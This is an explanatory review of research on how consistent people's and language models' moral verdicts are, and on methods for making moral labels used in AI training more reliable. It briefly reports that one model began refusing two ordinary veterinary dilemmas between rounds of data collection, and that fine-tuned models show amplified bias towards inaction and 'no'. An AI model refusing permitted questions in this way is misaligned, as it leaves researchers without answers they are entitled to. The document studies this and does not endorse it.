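A few of the reported changes may be lasting. If 14% of people reverse their verdict in each round, and half of those who reverse in the earlier round do so again in the later one, about 8% of the others should reverse in the later round. People who had already reversed would then have about 11 times the others' odds of a later reversal. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found about five times the odds, but their estimate adjusts for differences between people and between dilemmas, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

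Collecting twenty answers from Ruth would show fairly accurately how often she says "wrong", but not whether the other 30% of her answers were mistakes or accurately reflected her doubts.

### Can both verdicts be right?

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that a person who gives inconsistent moral verdicts has a problem whatever the cause, unless she had a good reason to change her verdict. Unlike ordering pasta one day and pizza the next, calling capital punishment immoral one day and not immoral the next needs explaining, because two incompatible verdicts on the same act in the same circumstances can't both be correct. If she has no independent way to tell which is correct, she has no grounds for trusting either. They compare this to disagreeing with an equally competent person, except that she is disagreeing with herself and so can't dismiss the other party as less competent.

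Some moral conflicts may have no single right answer. Bernard Williams argued in the 1960s that a person can have two real obligations and be unable to meet both, and that the one she fails to meet still binds her. Joseph Raz later described incomparable options, where neither is better and they aren't equally good. If two patients had exactly equal claims to a kidney, one extra month of expected life for patient A should put patient A first. If it doesn't, their claims were never equal, and there may be no fact about who should come first.

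This reply works well for choices. If the two patients are incomparable, Ruth can pick A on Monday and B on Friday without making a mistake, because picking A doesn't commit her to saying picking B would be wrong.

It is less able to excuse a change from "wrong" to "not wrong". If there is no fact about whether the shopper did wrong, both of Ruth's verdicts were too definite. If the case is a dilemma in which every option wrongs somebody, "wrong" was the correct answer both times. Either way, she made at least one error. The people who changed sides in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study could have chosen "neither" instead.

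### Which answer should a model follow?

Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow a person's earlier preference, the later one, both, their average or none of them. They say that it depends on why the preference changed, and the four explanations do lead to different policies:

- After a slip, the model should follow the person's usual answer and ignore the odd one out.
- If the person has no view, the model shouldn't treat either answer as a preference. Keswani and colleagues suggest showing people more cases until their preferences are better formed.
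- If the person is ambivalent, the model should report the split, because picking one side would hide half of what she thinks.
- After a reasoned change, it should follow the later answer.

Averaging a person's ratings on a graded scale works well when they differ because of small reporting errors. It can badly misrepresent ambivalence, though, because averaging a 2 and a 6 gives a 4, or "neither", a view the person may never have held.

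The same recorded choices can have different explanations, and a mistaken one can lead to the opposite of the right policy. Some participants in the kidney study came to rely on fewer features. If they were tired and taking shortcuts, a model should follow their earlier choices, but if they had worked out what mattered most to them, it should follow the later ones.

Every training method treats inconsistent verdicts in some way, even if the developer hasn't chosen how. Some methods give more weight to recent choices, which works when a person has changed her mind for a reason but makes a model of an ambivalent person follow her latest mood. Others treat occasional departures from a person's usual verdict as errors, which is right for slips but erases the minority side of a real conflict. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) advises developers to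 reduce the disagreement that comes from mistakes and keep the disagreement that comes from raters' beliefs and experiences. This advice is about disagreement between raters. Inconsistency in one ambivalent rater is harder to classify, because her answers reflect her beliefs but vary as errors do.

When a kidney has to be allocated, reporting a split isn't enough, so the system could show the person both of her answers and ask which one she stands by. This is close to Keswani and colleagues' suggestion of pointing out inconsistencies. If Ruth says she misread the question on Friday, she probably slipped. If she repeats her friend's argument about the shop, she probably changed her mind, and if she says both answers still seem right, she is probably ambivalent. Her explanation is only a clue, since some people would rather invent a reason than admit they didn't have one.

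## Are language models more sensitive to wording than people are?

Language models are more sensitive to wording than people are, at least when researchers reverse a moral question so that the same verdict needs a "no" instead of a "yes". In the best direct comparison, reversing the question shifted the answers of four language models two to seven times as much as it shifted people's. It's harder to say whether models are more sensitive to rewording in general, because researchers have tested dozens of versions of a question on models but seldom more than two on the same people.

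The answer matters to developers who collect labels from a model instead of from people, as Bansal and colleagues did to train their reward models.

### Chance or wording?

A language model calculates how probable each possible next word is, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt (the text given to the model) can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less probable words.

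Suppose a model judges that the shopper who kept the extra ten pounds did wrong in 90% of runs with one wording, and in 30% of runs with another. One run of each gives conflicting verdicts 66% of the time, but two runs of the same wording also conflict 30% of the time on average (18% for the first wording and 42% for the second). The change of wording therefore adds 36 points. This is the square of the gap between 0.9 and 0.3, and the same rule holds for any two rates p and q:

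[p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q] − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

Researchers can separate the effect of wording from chance variation in a model's answers by running each prompt many times. They couldn't do the same with Ruth, because she would remember her earlier answers if they asked her about the shopper fifty times.

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Haonan Huang repeated prompts in this way for twenty dilemmas and ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, and collected 1.35 million answers. One set of prompts asked for graded ratings and varied the term in the question (what was acceptable, what was right or what the person should do), the direction of the scale and its length (up to 10 or up to 100). For a typical model, chance accounted for about a tenth of the variation in its ratings of a dilemma, and the form of the question accounted for the rest. The term made the biggest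 difference, and the length of the scale hardly mattered.

These shifts were small compared with the differences between dilemmas. On a scale from −1 to 1, a model's rating of a dilemma typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between forms, while its ratings of different dilemmas spanned at least 1.35. Yes-or-no answers could shift much more, by up to 0.9.

### The same dilemmas for people and models

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave people and models the same dilemmas in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, lists the models as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 Instruct. All four are now old. In the first study, the models and a representative sample of 285 Americans answered 13 moral dilemmas, about issues such as assisted suicide, and nine problems that set self-interest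 against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought.

People tend to prefer doing nothing in moral dilemmas, and the models preferred it more strongly. The models' bias was particularly clear in the problems about self-interest. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but almost always when it meant carrying on as before.

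A second study, with 474 people, found that most of the models were also biased towards the word "no". In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, you're on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. Do you leave the call to help? Do you stay on the call rather than help? Answering "no" to both questions is contradictory, because it means refusing both to leave and to stay. A bias towards inaction would instead produce "no" to leaving and "yes" to staying.

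A third study, with 491 people, used everyday situations adapted from the Reddit forum that also supplied cases for ETHICS and SCRUPLES. These are the main figures that 404 Media reports:

| | People | The four models |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the altruistic option when it required action | About half | About half |
| Chose the altruistic option when it required no action | About half | 99.25% on average |
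| Gap between "yes" and "no" in the everyday situations | 4.6 points | 9.8 to 33.7 points |

The bias towards "no" varied between models. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reported that GPT-4o didn't have it.

The 4.6-point gap for people may understate how often individuals contradicted themselves, because opposite tendencies cancel out in a group average. A single model is more like one person, so its gap isn't reduced in this way. But averaging the four models' gaps would still give at least twice the human figure, so cancelling out can't explain the whole difference.

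Rewording can also shift people's answers by much more than 4.6 points. Americans' answers to an old survey question differed by 16 points depending on whether it asked about forbidding or allowing speeches, and describing lives as saved or lost changes approval by perhaps 10. So the comparison shows that models were worse than people at recognising a question and its opposite, but not that people are steady under every kind of rewording.

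### "Case 1" or "(A)"

Changing the names of the options can be enough to change a model's answer. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) used pairs of accidents from the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. They wrote 16 versions of the prompt. Some swapped the order of the accidents, some called them "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2", and some changed only the punctuation between sections. They also tried clear cases, in which the car could either kill pedestrians or spare them.

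| Model | Changed answers, "Case" versions | Changed answers, "(A)/(B)" versions | Same answer in all 16 versions | Correct in all versions, clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48% | 58% | 0% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 41% | 0.01% | 27% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34% | 42% | 1% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16% | 25% | 13% | 65% |

The two columns of changed answers are averages, and compare each version with the original prompt.

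Oh and Demberg conclude that these models can't reliably reason about moral dilemmas. However, they ran the models at a temperature of 0.6 and didn't report how often an answer changed when they repeated the original prompt. For Llama 3.1 70B, four minor edits each changed between 11% and 12% of answers. Since these edits have little in common, much of that rate is probably random variation between runs. Swapping the order of the accidents changed 19% of answers and swapping the names "Case 1" and "Case 2" changed 37%, so those effects are more likely to be real.

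The test of 16 identical answers is also harder to pass than it seems. On the hard kidney pairs, people gave their usual answer about 86% of the time. Someone that consistent would give 16 identical answers only 9% of the time (0.86¹⁶), which is close to the best model's 13%. A real group would do better than 9%, because some people rarely change their answers. On the easy pairs, where people gave their usual answer over 99% of the time, the same calculation gives at least 85%, well above the best model's 65% on clear cases.

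A model's preference for one option name can easily look like a moral preference. Oh and Demberg found that an earlier study, which used this kind of prompt to work out what models value, had unbalanced options. Saving more people was "Case 1" about three-quarters of the time, and so was saving pets instead of humans. A model that always answered "Case 1" would have seemed to favor saving more people and to value pets above humans.

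Models can also be sensitive to things that hardly affect people. Oh and Demberg cite research on survey questions by Tjuatja and colleagues (2024), in which typos and scrambled letters significantly changed models' answers, although earlier research had found that people cope with such changes.

### Are newer models steadier?

Larger models tend to be steadier than smaller ones from the same family, but newer models aren't always steadier than older ones. Some of the evidence comes from MoralChoice, a 2023 dataset by Scherrer and colleagues. The original study tested 28 models on about 1,360 clear and ambiguous scenarios, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT, Claude & Co share moral values*. Those models are now outdated, but in *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) turned 218 of the ambiguous scenarios into pairs of questions for newer ones.

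In one pair, you have hit a deer with your car and it is suffering. In the first version, a friend will put it down if you ask, and the question is whether you will ask. In the second, the friend is about to put it down, and the question is whether you will stop him. Consistent answers would be "yes" and then "no" in favour of ending the deer's suffering, or "no" and then "yes" against killing it.

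| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

Tossing a coin for each answer would give consistent verdicts half the time, and the smallest Gemma and Llama models did slightly worse. In five other models, the rate of "no" to both ranged from 6% for GPT-4o, the oldest of the five, to 25% for GLM-4.6, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek Chat in between.

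The percentages would be lower for ordinary cases. Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which a model gave opposite verdicts when told to reason like different kinds of moral philosopher. This selection raised the average rate of "no" to both from about 17% to 30% across the eight models in the table. They also tested no people, and their test can't separate a bias towards inaction from a bias towards the word "no", because "no" means doing nothing in every question.

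Huang separated more of the possible causes by changing a single word in the prompt, from "Do you approve?" to "Do you oppose?", and also varying which answer came first and whether the model had to reply with "yes" and "no" or with neutral letters. Biases can offset each other. Gemini 3 Flash showed almost no overall preference for "yes" or "no", but Huang attributes this partly to a pull towards the word "no" and an opposite pull towards whichever option came first. GPT-5.4 mini really was robust when it answered without reasoning. It showed almost no bias even though it was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas, where wording has the most room to affect the answer.

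Some of the newest models in the study looked unbiased when Huang only reversed the question, but favoured the same side, yes or no, when letters replaced those words. The effect was largest in GPT-5.6 Luna and mostly disappeared when Huang rewrote the whole question instead of changing one verb.

Letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers often helps. It greatly reduced the apparent yes-or-no bias of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reduced that of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5 by less, but GPT-5.4 mini became more biased. Lee and colleagues found that models answered "no" to both questions less often when they first reasoned step by step or stated a moral principle, and more often when they had to give a tentative answer and then argue against it. The first two methods also produced more answers of "yes" to both, so they partly replaced one contradiction with another.

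### Does the bias come from training?

The best evidence suggests that the biases towards inaction and towards "no" come from fine-tuning, the further training that turns a model of general text into a chatbot. In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot had both biases. Neither bias appeared in the version without fine-tuning or in Centaur, a version fine-tuned on people's answers in psychology experiments.

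Centaur's result suggests that training on human answers doesn't produce these biases by itself. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the biases came from efforts to make the model behave as the company and its users thought a good chatbot should. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't show which part of chatbot training is responsible. The model could have learned caution from human ratings of its answers, written examples of good replies, or rules about safety. The comparison also covers only one family of models. A model without fine-tuning might show neither bias just because its answers are close to random, so it would help to know how often each version gave the same verdict twice.

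Neither Oh and Demberg nor Lee and colleagues tested the effect of training. None of this research traces the biases to moral judgment labels in particular.

### What would a fair comparison look like?

A model that answers each prompt in a new session has no memory of the previous one, and it can't be tired or in a bad mood. A change in Ruth's mood between answers can make her look more sensitive to wording than she is, while remembering her first answer can make her look less sensitive.

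Most experiments on people show each person only one version of a scenario, so they can't count how many people change their verdict when the wording changes, which is what researchers count in models. Giving people and models the same wording doesn't solve this. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet on 12 scenarios that people had already judged. This can show whether the models' verdicts match people's, but not how easily rewording would change either.

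A fairer experiment would retest some people with a new wording and others with the original wording, then subtract the second group's rate of conflicting verdicts from the first group's. Researchers could do the same subtraction for each model and compare the results. They should also let the models reason before answering, because people can think for as long as they like. Lee and colleagues allowed the models only a "yes" or "no" in their main test.

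### Consistently saying "no"

Repeating the same word does not necessarily make a model consistent. Gemma 3 12B contradicted itself by giving the same answer to both questions in 56% of the pairs, while Llama 3.1 70B did so in only 16%. Measuring consistency by whether the word stayed the same would therefore wrongly rank Gemma far above Llama.

Ruth contradicted herself in this way once, when she said that keeping the money was neither wrong nor permissible. A model that answers "no" to everything contradicts itself whenever it is asked both whether an act is wrong and whether it is permissible, but it would get a perfect score on a retest that repeated the same question.

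Consistent content isn't enough either. If a model condemned every act, however the question was put, its labels would be consistent but worthless, because they wouldn't distinguish keeping ten pounds from returning it.

### Using models as raters

Averaging a hundred labels from one model given the same prompt leaves in any bias towards "no", whereas the slips and moods of a hundred people partly cancel out. In Huang's graded ratings, chance caused only about a tenth of the variation, so extra repeats could remove at most that tenth, and varying the question would help more. Adding other models helps only if their biases differ, and the four that Cheung and colleagues tested shared a preference for inaction.

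A developer who uses a model as a rater should therefore ask each question in both directions and with the options in both orders. If the answers conflict, people should judge the case, because picking one of the model's answers would record an effect of the wording as a moral judgment. This would be expensive for hard cases, since even Llama 3.1 70B contradicted itself on about one in six of the 218 pairs. It would cost much less for clear cases, where the same model chose to spare the pedestrians more than 99% of the time when the options were called "Case 1" and "Case 2".

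Another method is to remove the fixed options. Huang had models state in their own words what they would do, and had two other models sort the replies. The models committed to a course of action in 97.5% of the replies, and the two sorting models agreed on 99.3% of them. A typical model's verdicts correlated at 0.87 with its graded ratings. These results show that the method records a model's verdict more clearly, but not that people would agree with the verdict.

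A model can also change between batches of labels. Between two rounds of Huang's data collection, Claude Sonnet 4.6 began refusing to answer two dilemmas about a vet, although its name stayed the same. Developers should therefore record the date of every label and regularly repeat some old cases, as they would with a human rater.

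## What makes moral labels more reliable, and at what cost?

Adding raters is the most dependable way to make moral labels more reliable, and it works better than asking the same raters again. Varying the wording of the question costs almost nothing and reduces a kind of error that extra raters can't. Most evidence for the other remedies comes from other tasks, such as labeling hate speech or emotions, so how well they work on moral verdicts is less certain.

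| Remedy | Variation it reduces | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| More raters | Severity, personal differences and occasion noise | Arithmetic, toxicity and safety labels |
| Repeat answers | Occasion noise | Guessing contests, kidney patients |
| Several wordings | Question wording effects | Arithmetic only |
| Weighting raters by accuracy | Carelessness, and sometimes honest dissent | Simulations, politeness, offensiveness |
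| One model output per rater | Occasion noise | Hate speech, emotions |
| Best-worst scaling | Severity | Positive and negative words |
| Training and discussion | Different readings of a rule | Hate speech, subjectivity |

### New raters or repeat answers?

In the invented ratings used earlier, severity had a variance of 0.4, stable personal differences 0.9 and occasion noise 0.7. Suppose several people rate the shopper who kept the extra ten pounds, and a developer averages their ratings. Ruth's severity and her feelings about tills are the same however often she answers, but each answer brings new occasion noise. Averaging independent errors divides their variance by the number of errors, so:

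error variance = (severity + personal differences) / raters + occasion noise / (raters × answers per rater)

The table shows four ways to collect ten labels. The last column, the square root of the variance, is the typical error in points on the seven-point scale.

| Raters | Answers each | Error variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.13 + 0.07 = 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.26 + 0.07 = 0.33 | 0.57 |
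| 2 | 5 | 0.65 + 0.07 = 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.30 + 0.07 = 1.37 | 1.17 |

Occasion noise contributes 0.07 in every row because every row has ten answers. The rest of the error comes from lasting differences between raters, and it is smallest when every answer comes from a different person. So for a fixed number of labels, adding new raters reduces the error at least as much as asking the same raters again, and the two are equal only if raters have no lasting differences. But halving the typical error takes four times as many raters.

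Even endless repeats from one person are worth surprisingly little. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, give a formula for how many people's single answers would be just as accurate:

1 + occasion noise / lasting differences between people = 1 + 0.7/1.3 = 1.54

They tested this with nearly 1.2 million guesses by visitors to Dutch casinos of how many objects were in a giant plastic champagne glass. After removing the effect of learning over time, they found that averaging endless guesses from one person would be as accurate as averaging one guess each from 1.46 to 1.57 people. This question had a correct answer, unlike the shopper case, but the arithmetic of averaging is the same.

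Averaging two guesses from the same person improved accuracy more when the person waited between them. The improvement was 16% to 18% for guesses entered together and about 30% for guesses entered more than five weeks apart. People chose their own timing, so the delay may not explain the whole difference.

Measuring occasion noise and learning one person's view still require repeated answers from the same person. Averaging five answers from Ruth cuts the occasion noise from 0.7 to 0.14. Her neighbour's answers can't replace these repeats because they reflect the neighbour's own view.

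Repeat judgments can be hard to collect, however. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, only 132 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed all five sessions. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) adds that retesting takes time and money, and that raters may become careless or lower their standards as the extra work tires them.

Hiding a few repeats among new items is a cheaper way to check whether raters are consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored the similarity of pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale, then saw some pairs again later in reverse order. No repeat score differed from the original by more than one point. Yet different raters agreed poorly on whether the responses had similar meanings, with an alpha of 0.33. Together, these results suggest lasting differences between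 raters, although a one-point margin is generous on a five-point scale.

### More cases or more raters per case?

A developer with a fixed budget also has to choose between labelling many cases and collecting many labels per case. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied this choice for test sets used to compare two models. They simulated one model that answered as people do and another with some of its answers scrambled, then counted how many human labels it took to show that the first was better. With a suitable measure of performance, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough on each of five datasets, nearly always with more than ten raters per item.

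Whether to add cases or raters per case depends on what the test measures. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, explain that adding cases generally helps more if the model only has to match the majority label, while adding raters per case helps more if it has to match the full range of opinion.

These simulations treated every label as coming from a different person. In practice, the same people label many items, so one harsh rater affects every item they label. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounted for this using real raters' labels. The table shows the smallest number of labels needed to distinguish the models when 30% of one model's answers were scrambled, with the best number of raters per item in brackets.

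| Test | Ignoring recurring raters | Allowing for them |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, majority label | 500 (1) | 2,500 (1) |
| Toxic comments, share giving each answer | 500 (9) | 1,000 (20) |
| Chatbot safety, majority label | 5,000 (40) | 5,000 (40) |
| Chatbot safety, share giving each answer | 1,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) |

With 100 labels per conversation, a thousand labels would cover only ten conversations. That is enough in the simulation because the scrambling affects every kind of conversation equally. But a real model might judge theft well and accidents badly, and a test with ten cases could easily miss that. A moral benchmark therefore needs a wide range of cases, even if a smaller set would pass the statistical test.

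Spreading labels across more items can also be better when the aim is to predict how people will label many different items. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), which mainly used emotion labels, found that this beat concentrating labels on fewer items at all 15 budgets tested, significantly at 14 of them.

### Mixing the wordings

Extra raters can't remove the effect of a wording they all see. Suppose, as before, that each of two wordings has its own effect on the cases, with a variance of 0.5, and that the developer wants to know what the two have in common. Ten raters who all see one wording give an error variance of 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.70, and a million raters would still leave 0.50. With five raters on each wording, the error variance is 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45, which is lower than any number of raters could achieve with one wording.

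Asking opposite questions can work even better. If people tend to answer "no", asking "Was it wrong?" makes the shopper look too innocent, and asking "Was it acceptable?" makes her look too guilty. After the developer reverses one set of answers, the two errors at least partly cancel out. This works only if both questions measure the same judgment, which questions about wrongness and blame do not.

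A large gap between wordings or response formats can also identify a fragile case, whose label depends on how the developer asked. But with five raters per wording, chance typically produces a gap of about 0.9 points in this example, nearly as large as the typical real gap of 1 point. With 50 raters per wording, chance produces a gap of only about 0.3 points. A small project can therefore estimate how much wording matters across the dataset, but it would need many more raters to identify the fragile cases.

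No published study appears to have tested whether mixing wordings makes moral labels more reliable, so the case for it rests on this arithmetic and on the size of the wording effects found so far.

### Weighting raters by how often they seem right

Majority voting gives a careful rater and someone who clicks at random the same influence. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates the labels and the raters' accuracy together:

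1. Start with the majority label for each case.
2. Estimate how often each rater gives each answer when the label is "wrong" and when it is "not wrong".
3. Recalculate the labels, giving more weight to raters who seem accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) introduced MACE, a model that assumes a rater either gives the correct label or ignores the case and answers from personal habit, such as always clicking "no". The model estimates how often each rater answers from habit and the most likely label for each case.

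Suppose Ruth is right 95% of the time, and her brother and neighbour 60% of the time. They say the shopper did wrong, and Ruth says she didn't. If both labels are equally common and the raters make errors independently, the likelihoods are:

"wrong": 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.018

"not wrong": 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.152

The method would choose Ruth's answer with 89% confidence (0.152 out of 0.170), which is sensible if the other two weren't reading the question.

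Weighting raters by their estimated accuracy is much less sensible when their disagreements are sincere. Suppose a minority of raters sincerely disagree with the majority on 30% of cases. A method that assumes one correct label per case will count that disagreement as error and put the minority's accuracy at about 70%. A single majority rater with an estimated accuracy of 95% then multiplies the odds of a label by 19, while three minority raters together multiply them by only about 13. The method would therefore side with the majority rater over the three minority raters, even on a case where both groups hold the same view and the majority rater clicked the wrong button.

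Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group. As the groups disagreed about more items, majority voting, Dawid and Skene's method and MACE stayed accurate about the majority's views but made more errors about the minority's. The NUTMEG method, which estimates a separate label for each group, recovered most of the minority's views too. Its estimates of raters' competence correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

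The simulation favoured NUTMEG because it assumed that everyone in a group shared the same correct label and that the researchers knew each rater's group. On real ratings, with groups based on age, gender, race and education, NUTMEG's labels produced better models of politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness. NUTMEG also needs more labels per item when a group is small. In the simulation, five labels per item gave 92% accuracy for a group that made up 30% of raters, but a group that made up 10% would have needed more than 15.

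Two people of the same age and gender can have opposite views on keeping extra change, so grouping annotators by demographics may not help much with moral labels. Repeating cases is a fairer way to check for carelessness, because someone who disagrees with the majority but gives the same answer a week later probably isn't clicking at random.

### Keeping every rater's answer

Soft labels record the share of raters who gave each answer, which avoids having to choose a single answer and requires no extra ratings. But a share based on a few raters is very rough. If a case divides people evenly, the typical error in the share is 29 percentage points with three raters, 16 with ten and 7 with fifty.

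A model can instead learn to predict each rater's labels separately. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) trained BERT this way on 27,665 social media posts that 18 raters had labelled for hate speech. Most of the model was shared, but each rater had a separate output. The majority vote of these outputs matched the raters' majority labels with an F1 of 0.595, compared with 0.573 for a model trained on the majority labels. Training took about two minutes longer than the usual 20. Training 18 separate models took more than two and a half hours and gave a lower F1, 0.535.

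The improvement in F1 is small, but the separate outputs also predicted disagreement between people better than standard measures of model uncertainty. The outputs disagreed much more when the vote was wrong than when it was right, so a developer could send the posts with the most disagreement to a person for review.

The method needs many labels from each rater. The 18 raters had labelled about 4,800 posts each, enough for much of their occasion noise to cancel out. In a second dataset, on emotions, some raters had labelled fewer than 100 posts. On that dataset, the model with separate outputs did better than the usual one for only two of six emotions. When Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept only raters with more than 1,000 labels, it did better for four.

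Ivey and colleagues found that, for politeness, training on every individual label can be worse than cleaning the labels first. Still, it makes sense to store each answer with an anonymous rater number, because a developer can calculate a majority label later but can't recover the individual answers from a majority label.

The kidney study is the closest test on moral choices. Its individual networks beat the pooled model, but the two kinds of model also differed in design, so separate training may not explain the whole advantage.

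### Choosing the best and the worst

In best-worst scaling, a rater sees several cases, usually four, and picks the two extremes, such as the most wrong and the least wrong. If a rater picks A as the most wrong and D as the least, she has judged A worse than B, C and D, and B and C worse than D. Her two choices therefore give five of the six possible comparisons, all except B against C. A case's score is the share of times raters chose it as most wrong minus the share of times they chose it as least wrong.

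Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad found in 2017 that best-worst scaling, in which a rater picks the highest and lowest of four items, gave more repeatable scores than a rating scale when people judged how positive or negative words and phrases were. Moral cases take longer to read than words and phrases, and a rater has to read four of them to make two choices.

The main advantage is that a harsh rater can't call everything very wrong. In the invented dataset, removing differences in raters' severity would cut the error variance for ten raters from 0.20 to 0.16, about the same as adding two or three raters. But the developer could get almost the same benefit at no extra cost by subtracting each rater's average from their ratings, as long as everyone rates a large random selection of cases.

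Best-worst scaling also shares the drawbacks of other comparisons, including that it can't show whether even the least wrong of four acts is acceptable.

### Training raters to agree

Before Myanmar's 2020 election, Nkemelu, Shah and colleagues trained eight Burmese speakers to label Facebook posts (*Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts*, 2022). The raters worked in pairs. Both partners labelled the same 100 posts independently, then discussed their disagreements with each other and the project's facilitator. Over four rounds with different posts, average agreement rose from 68.75% to 93%.

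But the raters had also nearly stopped calling posts hateful, with the share falling from 36% in the first round to 6% in the second and 5% in the fourth. Chance agreement, calculated from each rater's counts, rose from about 59% to 90%, so kappa rose only from about 0.24 to 0.31.

The counts also allow a rough estimate of how often partners flagged the same posts:

| Out of 400 posts | Both partners said "hateful" | Only one did |
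|---|---|---|
| First round | About 80 | 125 |
| Fourth round | About 7 | 28 |

When at least one partner called a post hateful, the other agreed about 40% of the time in the first round and about 20% in the fourth. The raters had apparently learned that the project's definition of hate speech was narrow. It excluded attacks on the military, for example, because soldiers aren't a protected group. Learning this was an improvement if the raters had misunderstood the rule, but it isn't good evidence that they became better at recognising the posts that broke it.

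*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports a similar puzzle. When raters first scored how subjective 250 texts were, no two people's scores correlated above 0.24. When two of them scored the texts again, their new scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, but only at 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier scores. They may have learned a shared standard. But the researchers grouped the texts by how far apart the first scores were, and if they also chose which texts to rescore this way, some of the largest disagreements would probably have shrunk even without a shared standard.

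Training is more questionable when the label is supposed to record a person's own moral view. A facilitator can reasonably point out that Ruth missed the sentence where the shopper notices the extra money. But if the facilitator persuades her that keeping the money was fine, the labels will agree more and the dataset will no longer record Ruth's own opinion. A developer can reduce this risk by training raters on the instructions and the facts of practice cases, but not on verdicts.

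A study could test what training does by having raters judge the same cases before and after it, and comparing them with a group that gets no training. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) used the before-and-after part of this design for texts about social influence. If training mainly reduces carelessness, each rater should judge repeated cases more consistently afterwards. If it only teaches raters a shared answer, they should agree more on the kinds of cases they discussed, but not on new kinds.

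### A design for 1,000 cases

A developer could combine several of these remedies for about 10% more than the cost of an ordinary project:

1. Recruit 100 raters and give each of them 100 random cases, arranged so that every case gets ten ratings.
2. Randomly assign each rater to a wording. Half rate how wrong each act was, and half rate how acceptable it was.
3. A week later, have everyone judge ten of their cases again. Half of each group keep the same wording, and the other half switch.
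4. Store every answer with the rater's number, the wording and the date.

If a case takes 20 seconds and raters earn $12 an hour, as they did in the kidney study, the first 10,000 labels cost about $670 and the 1,000 repeats about $67. Recruiting people and reminding them to return would add to both costs.

Some people won't return for the retest. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's dilemma study, about 62% of people gave usable answers a week later. At that rate, the developer would have about 310 repeat answers to the same wording and 310 to the other wording. If 14% of verdicts reversed under the same wording and 20% under the other, the six-point gap would measure how much the change in wording adds to ordinary inconsistency, and it would be just large enough to distinguish from chance.

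The design has fewer than one repeat per case, which is too few to show which cases people waver on. The developer could pay for 40 more raters on each of the 50 cases where the two wordings differ most, but those 2,000 labels would cost twice as much as all the repeats.
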